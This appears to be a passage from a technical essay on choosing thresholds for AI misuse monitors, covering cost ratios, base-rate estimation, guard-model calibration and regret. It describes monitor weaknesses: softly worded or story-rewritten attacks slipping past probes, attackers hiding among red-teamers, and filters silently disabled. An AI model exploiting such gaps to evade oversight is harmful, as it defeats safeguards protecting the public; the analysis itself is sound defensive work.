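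Some people would accept this conclusion. A false alarm does limited damage, and the company can apologise and repair most of it, whereas nobody can undo an engineered pandemic. The people who would die in one also get no say in the threshold. On this view, a severe enough harm should determine the threshold even if its probability is tiny, and a company that finds the resulting false alarms intolerable should not offer the dangerous capability to the public.

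The closest formal statement of the argument is the dismal theorem, which the economist Martin Weitzman published in a 2009 paper on climate change. Extreme disasters are so rare that nobody can learn from experience how likely they are. An estimate that accounts for this uncertainty has a fat tail, meaning that the probability of a disaster falls only slowly as its size increases. Weitzman showed that, under common assumptions about how badly extreme losses affect people, the expected value of one guaranteed extra unit of future consumption is infinite, so society should be willing to give up almost anything today to secure it.

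The average cost of a disaster can be infinite even if costlier disasters are less likely. Suppose that the least harmful disaster costs $1 billion, and that each tenfold increase in cost makes a disaster half as likely. Disasters costing $1 billion, $10 billion and $100 billion then have probabilities of 50%, 25% and 12.5%, and contribute $0.5 billion, $2.5 billion and $12.5 billion to the average. As the pattern continues, each contribution is five times the one before, so the sum grows without limit.

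One reply is to cap the loss. The economist William Nordhaus objected that Weitzman's result depends on assuming that well-being falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, and that people don't pay unlimited amounts to avoid minute risks of extinction. In the example, a cap of $100 trillion, roughly the world's annual output, reduces the average to about $2 trillion. That makes R finite, but the largest step then accounts for 80% of the average, so the choice of cap largely determines R. A cap works better if the tail is thinner. If each tenfold increase in cost made a disaster a tenth as likely, every step would contribute the same amount, and raising the cap tenfold would add only one more step.

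A company can also set a constraint, such as a maximum false-positive rate or a minimum recall, instead of putting a cost on the catastrophe. A constraint is easier to state and check, but it still implies a judgement about costs. In the two-bell-curve example at the same base rate, flagging at most 0.1% of harmless requests gives a recall of 82% and implies an R of about 1,300. Requiring a recall of 99% means flagging 4.7% of harmless requests and implies an R of about 370,000. Both constraints sound sensible, but the second implies a cost for a miss nearly 300 times as high as the first.

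The third and most convincing reply is to count the harm done by false alarms properly. If a miss costs $10 million and a false alarm $1, R is 10 million. Lowering the threshold from the best value for the middle of the pathogen range to 0.85 then adds about 1.9 million false alarms and catches about four more harmful requests. That is worth doing only if the extra false alarms cost less than about $23 each. They could easily cost more once a fifth of all requests fail, because customers would leave for models with weaker monitoring, where the original system's flags can't prevent harm. Some blocked requests would also have helped to develop vaccines or secure hospitals. If the benefits of that work have a fat tail too, both costs in the ratio are unbounded, and the argument for flagging everything no longer holds.

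Anthropic justified its block on biology by the possibility of a catastrophe, but relaxed the block after two months, even though it could not have reduced the chance of a miss to zero. This is consistent with treating the cost of a miss as high but finite.

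## Measuring how rare harmful requests are

When harmful requests are rare, the threshold depends on the cost ratio R multiplied by the base rate π, so a tenfold error in π shifts the threshold as much as a tenfold error in R. Measuring π should be easier than estimating the cost of a pandemic, because it only requires counting, but companies publish few counts, and the published figures differ by a factor of more than 100,000.

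### Published figures and what they count

The estimates differ mostly because they count different things. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental health crisis. Finding these users poses the same statistical problem as finding harmful requests, although they are not misusing the system. *PreAct-Bench* assumes that about 8% of queries are malicious, to provide a realistic base rate for comparing monitors. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers a search for dangerous biology in chats with contractors.

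| Source | What it counts | Unit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | Users active in a week | 0.15% |
| OpenAI | Explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent | Messages | 0.05% |
| OpenAI | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | Users active in a week | 0.07% |
| OpenAI | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | Messages | 0.01% |
| *PreAct-Bench* | Malicious requests | Queries | about 8% |
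| Cunningham and colleagues | Requests marked for refusal | Queries to one Claude model | 0.05% |
| Anthropic | Flags for high-risk biology, without internal teams and deliberate tests | Transcripts per exchange | 0.00005% |

The measured rate depends most on the category of harm. The 8% figure comes from two studies of chatbot conversations, published in 2023 and 2024. One of them, *ToxicChat*, is about toxic language, which is far more common than requests for help with a pathogen. *PreAct-Bench* applies the figure to another kind of harm, AI agents that drift towards unethical acts, and acknowledges that it is only the closest available proxy.

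A base rate of 8% makes monitors look more precise than they would be if harmful requests were rarer. At that rate, *PreAct-Bench* reports a precision of 100% and a recall of 69% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The model raised no false alarms, but the test had at most 500 harmless cases, too few to rule out a false-positive rate of 0.6%. With that false-positive rate, precision would still be 91% at a base rate of 8%, but only about 0.1% at a base rate of 1 in 100,000.

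The rate also depends on whether it counts requests or users, and converting between the two requires knowing how harmful requests are spread among users. Suppose each user sends 100 requests a week and 1 request in 100,000 is harmful. If each harmful request comes from a different person, 1 user in 1,000 sends one that week. If the people responsible send 20 each, 1 user in 20,000 sends any.

Changing a definition can change a figure even when users behave the same. Constantin reported in August that Fable 5's biology blocks had fallen 85%, but the fall followed a change in the rules and the classifier, so it isn't evidence that dangerous requests had become rarer. A flag rate, such as the 0.05% of refusals, includes false alarms and leaves out misses, so it isn't a base rate. OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement can change its estimates considerably because the conversations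 are so rare.

Other published numbers have no denominator. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes selected cases of misuse from December 2025 to August 2026. *Anthropic Claims It Stopped Suspected Bioweapons Research Conducted With Claude* (Phelan, 2026) reports that five of them concern biology, including a request for a large survey of peptides in animal venom. Because these are only selected cases, there may have been many more.

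Anthropic's Transparency Hub lists 5,005 pieces of content that the company reported to the US clearing house for child abuse material in the second half of 2025. It also lists about 52,000 appeals against bans, of which 1,700, or about 3%, succeeded. This success rate doesn't measure the share of bans that were wrong, since many wrongly banned users may never appeal and some who do may be refused.

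### 133 million exchanges without a filter

The largest published search for harmful requests followed a mistake at Anthropic, whose classifiers against biological weapons did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate the answers. About 50,000 people had around 133 million exchanges there during that time, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off the blocking and the logging of flags, so the only way to find a dangerous conversation was to go back to the raw transcripts.

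Anthropic then had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, check every message people had sent in that period for harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations were potentially dual-use, meaning the information could serve legitimate or harmful ends.

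The upper limit this puts on the base rate depends on the scan's recall r (the share of harmful transcripts it catches), which is unknown. If a population like this one produces H harmful transcripts on average, the chance of catching none is e^(−rH). This chance falls to 5% when rH is 3, so H is below 3/r with 95% confidence.

| Recall of the scan | Upper limit on harmful transcripts | Per exchange |
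|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 1 in 44 million |
| 50% | 6 | 1 in 22 million |
| 10% | 30 | 1 in 4.4 million |
| 1% | 300 | 1 in 440,000 |

Even if the scan caught only 1% of harmful transcripts, the rate would be below the 1 in 100,000 assumed in the example of 10 million requests. The last column mixes units, because a transcript can contain several exchanges. If transcripts averaged five exchanges, the limits per transcript would be five times as high.

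The calculation assumes that the scan misses transcripts independently, but a contractor whose wording got past the scan once would probably get past it every time. This is a concern because monitors in Karne's experiment missed softly worded requests far more often than blunt ones. The scan also checked only what people wrote, so it could have missed a conversation in which just the answer was dangerous.

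Anthropic could estimate recall from the red-teaming. If its records showed that red-teamers had made dangerous biology requests in 500 transcripts, for example, the 378 flags would mean a recall of about 76%. Recall would probably be lower for someone trying to hide from Anthropic than for someone testing its model.

A real attacker could also hide easily among the red-teaming transcripts. Anthropic acknowledges that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have given them what they needed. A check of 30 of the 378 transcripts found none from an attacker, but up to about 34 of the 378 could still be. Even someone reading one of those might not be able to tell, since attackers and testers ask for the same things.

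Contractors are also an unusual population, because an employer knows who they are and pays them to use the model. Most of their conversations were also short. Finding no misusers among 50,000 contractors gives an upper limit of about 1 misuser per 17,000 people, even with perfect recall. A service with 100 million users could therefore have 6,000 misusers, if its users were like the contractors. Its users may well misuse the model more often, because the cases in Anthropic's September report show that some people came to Claude intending to misuse it.

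Anthropic's main worry was that the discovery made it more likely that similar gaps existed. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the document, thezvi (2026) agrees and suggests that someone who claims to have beaten the classifiers may well have avoided them altogether. Any estimate of π based on monitored traffic leaves such people out.

### Random samples and the rule of three

The most direct way to measure π is to label a random sample of requests, whatever their scores. If none of the n requests in the sample is harmful, π is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This rule of three holds because the chance of finding no harmful request in n is (1 − π)^n, which is close to e^(−nπ) and drops to about 5% when nπ is 3.

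Showing that a common kind of harm is below a given rate takes little labelling. If 300 labelled requests include no harmful ones, that puts the rate below 1%. Showing that π is below 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 labels with no harmful requests among them. At a minute each, that is 5,000 hours of reading, or about two and a half years of work for one person, and it only gives an upper limit on π. To estimate a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 20% of that rate, a company would need to find about 25 harmful requests, which would mean labelling about 2.5 million requests.

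A language model can do the labelling faster, but its mistakes matter more when the harm is rare. Suppose it wrongly labels 1 harmless request in 10,000 as harmful. In a sample of 300,000, it would flag about 30 harmless requests along with perhaps 3 harmful ones. A person can read those 33 in an hour and remove the mistakes, but won't see the harmful requests that the model labelled as harmless.

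Rare events often come in clusters, so a limit from one period is a poor guide to the next. In September 2026 Anthropic described a search of about 481 million transcripts for tests in which its models had reached the open internet. The search covered more material than the contractor review but did not target harmful requests. It found four such tests, all built by the same outside partner, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Misuse may be similarly clustered. If one person sends all 100 harmful requests in a month, the base rate could be zero the next month. A company that wants to know how many of its users are dangerous should therefore sample accounts and read everything each account sent.

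### Sampling more heavily at high scores

A classifier can make the search much more efficient. The company divides its traffic into bands by score, labels a larger share of the high-scoring bands, and weights each harmful request it finds by the number of requests its label represents. The table shows this method for the two-bell-curve example, with 10 million requests, 100 of them harmful, and 5,000 labels in each band.

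| Score | Requests | Harmful | Expected to be found | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | about 13,600 | 84 | 31 | 2.7 |
| 2 to 3 | about 214,000 | 14 | 0.3 | 43 |
| Below 2 | about 9,772,000 | 2 | 0.001 | 1,954 |

In the top band, reviewers would expect to find 31 harmful requests. Multiplying 31 by the weight of 2.7 gives an estimate of 84, with a standard error of about 12. A purely random sample of 15,000 requests would most likely contain no harmful requests.

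The estimate is least certain in the lowest band, where requests score below 2. Finding no harmful requests in a sample of 5,000 from this band would only show that the band contains fewer than about 5,900. The company would then know that its traffic contains at least 60 or so harmful requests, but could not rule out several thousand. If the sample from the lowest band included a single harmful request, the estimate would rise by 1,954.

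In real traffic, a well-disguised harmful request would fall in the lowest band, although the example has almost no harmful requests there. Banks have the same gap when they test only just below the alert threshold. A company can narrow the gap by choosing the bands with a second classifier of a different kind, which may give high scores to some of the requests that the first one misses.

### Correcting the flag rate for errors

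Doctors have a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978. The share of cases that get a flag is

flag rate = π × recall + (1 − π) × false-positive rate,

and solving for π gives

π = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate).

The formula works well when harm is common. *PreAct-Bench* gives the example of a detector that catches 90% of malicious queries and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. When 8% of queries are malicious, the detector flags 16.4% of all queries, about twice the true rate of harm. The formula corrects this to (16.4% − 10%) / (90% − 10%) = 8%. If the false-positive rate were really 11%, the same flag rate would give an estimate of 6.8%, which is still usable.

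At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, the same formula is useless. With a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the classifier flags 0.1009% of the 10 million requests. Nearly all of these flags are false alarms, and the estimate of π depends on the 0.0009 percentage points by which the flagged share exceeds the false-positive rate. The table shows how small errors in the measured false-positive rate change the results.

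| Measured false-positive rate | Estimated harmful requests |
|---|---|
| 0.09% | about 1,210 |
| 0.10% | 100 |
| 0.11% | about −1,010 |

An error of a hundredth of a percentage point in the false-positive rate changes the estimated number of harmful requests from 100 to more than a thousand, or to a negative number. To estimate π with a standard error of half its value, the company would have to know the false-positive rate to within about 5 in a million. That would take roughly 50 million requests that it already knows to be harmless, five times the traffic it is trying to measure. In general, the correction fails once π is much smaller than the uncertainty in the false-positive rate.

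The flag rate still gives an upper limit, since π can't be higher than the flag rate divided by the recall. Cunningham and colleagues' system marked 0.05% of queries for refusal. If its recall on real traffic is 90%, at most 0.056% of queries were harmful in the way it was built to detect. If its recall is 20%, the limit is 0.25%. Both limits are far above 1 in 100,000, but they rule out a rate near 8% for that kind of harm unless the classifier misses nearly all of it.

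### Estimating the base rate from unlabelled scores

Marco Saerens, Patrice Latinne and Christine Decaestecker published a method in 2002 that needs no new labels. It starts from a classifier that was well calibrated at some old base rate, and it uses the whole range of scores instead of counting flags. The steps are:

1. Take the old base rate as the first guess.
2. Convert every score to the guessed base rate, using the same conversion as Elkan's.
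3. Average the converted probabilities, and use the average as the next guess.
4. Repeat the conversion and the averaging until the guess stops changing.

Suppose a classifier trained on half harmful and half harmless requests gives 800 new requests a 10% probability of being harmful and 200 a 90% probability. The average is 26%, so harmful requests must be rarer than the 50% in the training data. Converting the scores to a base rate of 26% lowers them to about 4% and 76%, which average 18%. Repeating the conversion with each new average gives 15%, then 14%, and eventually settles at 12.5%. With only two possible scores, this matches Rogan and Gladen's estimate for a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10%.

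The method can do much better when there are many possible scores, because a few extremely high scores are strong evidence even when harm is rare. If the two bell curves were exactly right, it would estimate the 100 harmful requests in 10 million with a standard error of only about 22, without anyone having to read the requests.

The result depends almost entirely on the shape of the harmless curve far from its centre. Suppose the harmless scores have a standard deviation of 1.1 instead of the assumed 1. About 46 harmless requests then score above 4.88, where the company expects 5. Because the method attributes the additional high scores to harmful requests, it gives an estimate of about 8,000 harmful requests instead of 100. This 10% difference in spread would be hard to notice in a graph of the scores.

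Like Elkan's conversion, the method assumes that requests within each class look the same as before. An influx of security engineers would break this assumption and raise the estimated rate of cyberattack requests, even if none of the engineers wanted help with an attack. For a rare harm, the estimate is probably most useful as a warning that the traffic has changed. Someone then has to label requests to find out how.

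### How far to trust a guard model's confidence

This would be less of a problem if classifiers gave calibrated scores, because the average score would then equal the base rate. Most guard models, which are language models trained to classify requests and answers as safe or unsafe, are far from calibrated.

Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, used the expected calibration error to measure how closely a guard model's confidence matches its accuracy. They grouped each model's verdicts by confidence, found the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of correct verdicts, and averaged the gaps, weighted by group size. For Qwen3Guard, the average gap was about 14 percentage points. They also revealed prompts to several guard models a little at a time. The words "credit card details" alone made the conventional models very confident that a prompt was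 unsafe, and moving the phrase could reverse the verdict.

Their own model, LLaDA-Guard, has a gap of about 9 points. It hides parts of the text and tries to restore them twice, once assuming the text is safe and once assuming it is unsafe, then compares how well each assumption predicted the hidden words. This gives an estimate of the likelihood ratio, which the cost rule needs for raw scores. Lek and colleagues turn the ratio into a probability by assuming that harmful and harmless cases are equally common, so the probability needs Elkan's conversion on real traffic.

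General-purpose models are overconfident too. *PreAct-Bench* asked people to rate, from 0 to 5, how likely the early steps of a task were to lead to something unethical, and compared their ratings with how often a model predicted this over repeated runs. The human ratings were spread fairly evenly over the scale, while the prediction rates for most models, including GPT-5.4, clustered at the extremes.

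Being good at detection did not bring a model's ratings closer to human ratings. Google's Gemma3-27B had one of the best F1 scores, at 0.84, but of all the models compared, its ratings were furthest from the human ones. When the larger of two Qwen3 models reasoned before answering, its distance from the human ratings fell from 0.43 to 0.25, but its F1 also fell, from 0.80 to 0.59. Human ratings are an imperfect standard because the raters agreed only moderately and nobody knows the true probabilities.

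Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guard models on 12 public benchmarks and found average gaps of 14 to 29 points between confidence and accuracy on prompts. Several of the models gave most of their verdicts with confidence above 90%. On prompts that used jailbreaks, WildGuard had a high F1 of 92.8% but a gap of 34.9 points, so a user who looked only at the F1 would not have known that its confidence was unreliable.

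Simple fixes helped somewhat. For classifying answers, Liu and colleagues recommend temperature scaling, which makes all of a model's scores less extreme by the same factor. For classifying prompts, they found that contextual calibration worked better. It measures a model's bias towards one verdict when the input has no content, and then removes that bias.

A monitor can have a very small calibration error on real traffic and still be too inaccurate for rare harms. For example, it might give each of the 10 million requests a 0.1% chance of being harmful when the true rate is 0.001%. Its expected calibration error would be about 0.1 percentage points, far lower than that of any guard model in these tests, but it would overstate the probability of harm a hundredfold. With R at 1,000, the threshold is just under 0.1%, so the company would flag all 10 million requests.

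The scores only need to be right near the threshold, and a company can check this when the cost ratio is moderate. In the two-bell-curve example with R at 100, the threshold is a score of 3.73, where the chance of harm is about 1%. About 2,000 of the 10 million requests score between 3.5 and 4. One reviewer could label all of them in about a week and would find around 19 harmful ones, or 0.9%, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.6% to 1.5%. The band is still a little wide, since the true chance of harm rises from 0.4% at its lower end to 2.9% at its upper end.

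## Choosing a threshold when costs and base rate are uncertain

Reasonable estimates of the cost ratio R for a pathogen request differ by more than a factor of 100, and estimates of the base rate π can be just as far off. A company still has to choose a threshold, and how it chooses affects its losses even if the classifier stays the same. *A Unified View of Performance Metrics* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2012) calculated the average loss of a simple statistical model, assuming all relative costs were equally likely. The loss was 0.51 with the threshold fixed at 50%, 0.33 with the threshold taken from the cost formula, and 0.19 when the costs determined what share of cases to flag. For a decision tree, the corresponding losses were 0.38, 0.23 and 0.25, so the tree did better than the statistical model under the first two methods and worse under the third.

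### Putting best guesses into the formula

The obvious method is to estimate πR, put it into the formula and use the resulting threshold. If the estimate is a range, the right number to use is the average of the plausible values, not the middle one. When π is small, the expected cost per request, measured in false alarms, is

πR × miss rate + false-positive rate,

where the miss rate is 1 minus recall. This cost rises in proportion to πR, so the expected cost over all plausible values depends only on their average. For the pathogen request, the middle of the range for R was about 32,000, but the average is about 91,000, because a few very high values pull it up. In the two-bell-curve example with π at 1 in 100,000, using the average lowers the threshold from 2.29 to 2.02. False alarms then nearly double, from about 111,000 to 215,000 per 10 million requests.

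The weakness of this method is that the average depends heavily on the most extreme values someone is willing to consider. If the worst harm from a pathogen were $1 trillion instead of $100 billion, the average R would be 5.5 times as high.

The formula also needs accurate probabilities. In *Cost Curves*, Drummond and Holte (2005) set a simple classifier's threshold directly from the costs and base rate, using a small public dataset of sonar echoes. The classifier was close to optimal only in a narrow range where the two kinds of error mattered about equally. When πR was below about 0.25, as it often is for rare misuse, the classifier did considerably worse than never flagging anything.

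Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, studied the same weakness in medicine, where doctors often treat a patient's estimated risk as if it were correct. For example, an American guideline suggests considering preventive drugs when a woman's estimated five-year risk of breast cancer is above 1.66%, which implies an R of about 59. The threshold from the formula is the best one if the risk model has the right form and enough data. If the form is wrong, a different threshold may work better, so Dominitz and Manski recommend choosing the model and the threshold together. In their calculations, even badly specified models often came close to the best possible result with a suitable threshold, provided that the true risk never fell as the measured variable rose. Using a single threshold on a misuse score also requires that the true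 risk never falls as the score rises.

### Limiting the false-positive rate

Many engineers set a maximum false-positive rate instead of estimating costs. They lower the threshold until the monitor flags, say, 0.1% of harmless requests, and accept whatever recall results. With several classifiers, they choose the one with the highest recall at that limit. Statisticians call this the Neyman–Pearson criterion. Engineers can use it without estimating π or R, and a company has plenty of harmless requests for measuring the false-positive rate.

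It also makes engineers look at the part of the curve they will use. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) argues that average measures can hide failures at very low false-positive rates. It cites privacy research in which attacks designed to detect whether a record was in a model's training data had good average accuracy but identified no records at realistic thresholds.

But every such limit implies a cost ratio, as Youden's index does. The table gives the implied R for two assumed base rates in the two-bell-curve example.

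| Limit on false-positive rate | False alarms per 10 million | Recall | Implied R, π = 1/100,000 | Implied R, π = 1/10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 61% | 100 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 82% | 1,300 | 130 |
| 1% | 100,000 | 95% | 27,000 | 2,700 |
| 10% | 1,000,000 | 99.7% | 1.8 million | 180,000 |

Anthropic uses the 0.1% limit for several of its classifiers. Pramod and colleagues use the 10% limit in their benchmark, and they justify having a limit by the reviewer's fixed capacity. But at a base rate of 1 in 100,000, a 10% limit would make sense only if a miss were nearly two million times as bad as a false alarm.

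The implied ratio is also the number of new false alarms for each additional harmful request caught when the threshold is lowered slightly. With a 0.1% limit and a base rate of 1 in 100,000, it is about 1,300. People who can't put a number on the harm from a missed request may still be able to say whether catching one more is worth 1,300 false alarms. A company can estimate the ratio without assuming bell curves by labelling a sample of requests just below the threshold and dividing the number of harmless ones by the number of harmful ones.

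A single limit for both scam emails and pathogens is hard to justify unless the category with the higher cost ratio is rarer by the same factor. The limit also doesn't adjust when π changes. If harmful requests become ten times as common, the best threshold in the example falls by 0.58 points, but a company that keeps its 0.1% limit leaves its threshold unchanged, which implicitly lowers R from 1,300 to 130.

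Some recent work sets a limit on misses instead. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) defines safety risk as the share of malicious inputs that a guardrail lets through. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) sets a monitor's threshold to keep chosen error risks under control, either on average or with high probability. These guarantees protect against an unlucky sample, but they hold only if attackers send requests like those in the sample. A company also still has to justify a limit of 5% rather than 1%.

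### Flagging a fixed number of cases

Banks that investigate the hundred most suspicious cards each day use a quota instead of a limit on the false-positive rate. An AI company could do the same by ranking each day's requests by score and flagging the top k. Drummond and Holte call this workforce utilisation, because k is the number of cases the staff can handle. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) separates such quotas from decisions that a system can make one at a time. With a quota, whether the monitor flags a request depends on what other people sent that day.

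A quota guarantees a manageable workload, but it raises the threshold during an attack, when the threshold should fall. Suppose a company receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful, and flags the top 1,000. In the two-bell-curve example, the threshold is about 3.73, the flags include about 60 of the harmful requests, and the implied R is about 97. If the number of harmful requests then rises to 1,000 a day, they take up more of the quota, so the threshold rises to 3.91, recall falls from 60% to 54%, and the implied R drops to about 5. A company that kept R at 97 would instead lower the threshold to 3.16 and flag about 8,700 requests, of which 800 would be harmful.

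The quota works best when the limit on staff is real and can't be changed quickly. If a flag triggers an automatic block, no such limit exists, and there is little reason to block exactly 1,000 requests a day.

### Limiting harm among the requests that pass

Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, proposed a different limit in October 2026. They studied small, fast models that return a score instead of text, in settings where no human is available to decide doubtful cases. Their method limits the share of unflagged requests that are harmful, called the false omission rate. It works as follows:

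1. Choose a risk budget, such as 5%, and an acceptable chance that the procedure approves a bad threshold, such as 10%.
2. List candidate thresholds in a fixed order before looking at the labelled test requests.
3. For each candidate, count the requests below it and the harmful ones among them, and calculate how likely so few harmful ones would be if the true share equalled the budget.
4. Approve candidates as long as this probability is at most 10%, and stop at the first failure.
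5. Use the highest approved threshold. If there is none, block everything.

They compared this procedure with two simpler ones on 47 combinations of model and dataset, at six budgets. Setting the threshold equal to the budget, which would be safe with perfectly calibrated scores, exceeded the budget on new data in 42% of the settings where they could measure it. Choosing a threshold that met the budget on the labelled sample, with no safety margin, exceeded it in 52%. Their procedure exceeded it in 8%, but often yielded no threshold, including for 37 of the 47 combinations at the 5% budget.

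The method suits their test sets, in which 44% to 67% of the cases were positive, but it is nearly useless when harm is rare. If the monitor flags nothing, the share of unflagged requests that are harmful equals the base rate, π. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, that share is 1/5,000 of a 5% budget. The procedure looks for the highest threshold that meets the budget, so it would select one that flags almost nothing and label it safe.

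A smaller budget solves this problem but makes a threshold much harder to approve. When few requests are flagged, the false omission rate is approximately π times the miss rate. Requiring a recall of 90% at a base rate of 1 in 100,000 therefore means setting the budget at about 1 in a million. Approving a threshold would then take at least 2.3 million labelled requests below it, none of them harmful, compared with 45 for a 5% budget. A monitor with a recall of 92% would meet the requirement but have only about a 17% chance of passing, because the sample would probably contain at least one harmful request.

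The idea makes more sense if the limit applies only to requests just below the threshold, where banks take their below-the-line samples. With R at 100, the cost rule puts the threshold where 1% of requests are harmful. A 1% limit on the band just below it therefore constrains the choice of threshold, however small π is.

### Google's weights for the Gemini probes

A company can also give each error rate a weight and choose the threshold with the lowest weighted sum. The clearest published case comes from Kramár and colleagues, who described Google DeepMind's probes for cyberattack requests to Gemini in January 2026. They used these weights:

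- 5 for misses;
- 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks;
- 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic.

At any realistic base rate, weights of 5 on the miss rate and 50 on the false-positive rate treat a miss as far worse than a false alarm. The weights apply to error rates, not to individual errors, and ordinary requests vastly outnumber attacks, so the weights don't mean that a false alarm is ten times as bad as a miss. The expected cost weights the miss rate by πR and the false-positive rate by about 1, so πR is 0.1. For illustration, R is about 1,000 if 1 request in 10,000 is an attack and about 10,000 if 1 in 100,000 is.

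The weight of 2 also combines how bad a false alarm on a harmless security question is with how common such questions are. If they make up about 4% of harmless traffic, weights of 2 and 50 mean that a false alarm on a security question is as bad as one on any other harmless request. If they make up only 0.1%, the same weights mean that it is about 40 times as bad. That could be right, given how much some specialists lose from false alarms, but Kramár and colleagues describe occasional false alarms on such questions as acceptable.

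They trained each type of probe 100 times, kept the version with the lowest weighted error on one set of data, and tested it on another. An appendix gives results for earlier weights, when a miss had a weight of 1 instead of 5. The table shows both sets of results for the type of probe they selected.

| Error | Misses weighted 5 | Misses weighted 1 |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 0.2% |
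| False alarms on ordinary prompts with very long code | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 6.7% | 2.0% |
| False alarms on harmless security conversations | 11.5% | 1.6% |
| Missed short attacks | 8.6% | 16.7% |
| Missed attacks in very long prompts | 3.0% | 10.0% |
| Missed attacks spread over a conversation | 26.3% | 39.4% |
| Missed attacks using known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 7.7% |
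| Missed attacks that Gemini rewrote as stories | 42.5% | 69.6% |

With a weight of 1, πR is 0.02 and the implied R is a fifth as high. Kramár and colleagues decided that this produced too many misses and changed the weight to 5. Adjusting the weight this way is sensible when nobody knows the costs, because people can often judge a table of error rates more easily than a cost ratio. However, on 10 million ordinary short prompts, the probe would raise about 70,000 false alarms instead of 21,000.

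The selected probe's overall error of 2.64% is consistent with applying the weights to the average of each group of errors, which would count the five kinds of attack equally. If most real attackers rewrite their requests as stories, the true miss rate is closer to 42% than to the average of 17%, and the threshold that minimises the weighted sum is probably too high.

A weight combines the base rate with a cost, so it goes out of date when either changes, and later users can't tell which part to correct. *Parametric ROC Analysis and Optimal Cutoff Selection* (2026) notes that the base rates can be folded into the costs, but it keeps them separate to make the result easier to interpret. A company that publishes weights could also state the π and R behind them.

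### Cost curves and the smallest worst-case regret

Instead of relying on one estimate of πR, a company can look for a threshold that does reasonably well over a whole range. Drummond and Holte designed a graph for this purpose. Its horizontal axis is

x = πR / (πR + 1 − π),

which runs from 0, where only false alarms matter, to 1, where only misses do. The vertical axis is the expected cost as a share of the highest possible cost, which a classifier would incur if it got every case wrong:

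y = x × miss rate + (1 − x) × false-positive rate.

Each threshold is a straight line on this graph. In the two-bell-curve example, the line for the threshold with a 0.1% false-positive rate rises from 0.001 at the left edge to 0.18, its miss rate, at the right edge. Flagging nothing gives a line that rises from 0 to 1, and flagging everything gives one that falls from 1 to 0. The best threshold for a given πR is the one whose line is lowest there, and these lowest points form a curve called the lower envelope.

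An engineer can draw the graph without knowing π or R and then see where each threshold is useful. The 0.1% threshold beats having no monitor if πR is above 0.0012, and it beats flagging everything if πR is below 5.5. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, it is better than both for any R between about 120 and 550,000. This check is easy to forget. Drummond and Holte roughly reproduced a published comparison of training methods and found that, at two of its four cost ratios, always giving the same answer would have done better than the classifiers.

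They saw no need for a logarithmic scale because the axis runs only from 0 to 1. But one would probably help for rare misuse, since all values of πR up to 0.1 lie in the leftmost tenth of the graph.

A threshold's regret is the extra cost of using it instead of the best threshold, and it equals the vertical distance from the threshold's line to the lower envelope. Alaiz-Rodríguez, Guerrero-Curieses and Cid-Sueiro (2007), in *Minimax Regret Classifier for Imprecise Class Distributions*, trained classifiers to minimize the largest regret. To choose a threshold this way, a company first decides on a plausible range for πR. A threshold's regret is always largest at one end of the range, so the best choice is the threshold with equal regret at both ends.

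Suppose πR could be anywhere from 0.01 to 1, and the company measures regret, the extra cost compared with the best threshold, in false alarms. A threshold of 2.28 has the smallest worst-case regret, equivalent to about 88,000 false alarms per 10 million requests. Setting the threshold for πR = 0.1, the logarithmic middle of the range, gives 2.58 and a worst-case regret about four times as large. Measuring regret as the gap on Drummond and Holte's graph gives a threshold of 2.36 instead, because each cost on the graph is divided by the highest possible cost at that point.

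The method requires no probabilities for the values inside the range, but its result depends entirely on the range's endpoints. If the upper end were 10 instead of 1, the threshold would fall to 1.76, and the false-positive rate would rise from 1.1% to 3.9%. *Minimax Classifier for Uncertain Costs* (2012) proved a similar result for a list of possible cost matrices, showing that at most two of them determine the classifier with the smallest worst-case cost.

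Minimising the worst-case cost, rather than the worst-case regret, can give absurd results when the range of base rates has no limits. It usually leads to the threshold at which harmful and harmless requests have the same expected cost, so the base rate no longer affects the overall expected cost. With R at 10,000, the threshold in the example is 0.09 and flags 46% of harmless requests, which would be the best policy if 17% of all requests were harmful. *Discrete Box-Constrained Minimax Classifier for Uncertain and Imbalanced Class Proportions* avoids this by restricting the base rates to a chosen range.

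Uncertainty about πR doesn't change the decision for most requests. If πR lies between 0.01 and 1, the best threshold lies between 2 and 3.15, so the monitor should pass requests that score below 2 and flag those that score above 3.15. Only about 2% of requests fall in between. *Classification Under Uncertainty* (2020), which dealt with antibody tests when the share of infected people was uncertain, puts such cases in a third class that needs more information before a decision.

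### What a wrong estimate costs

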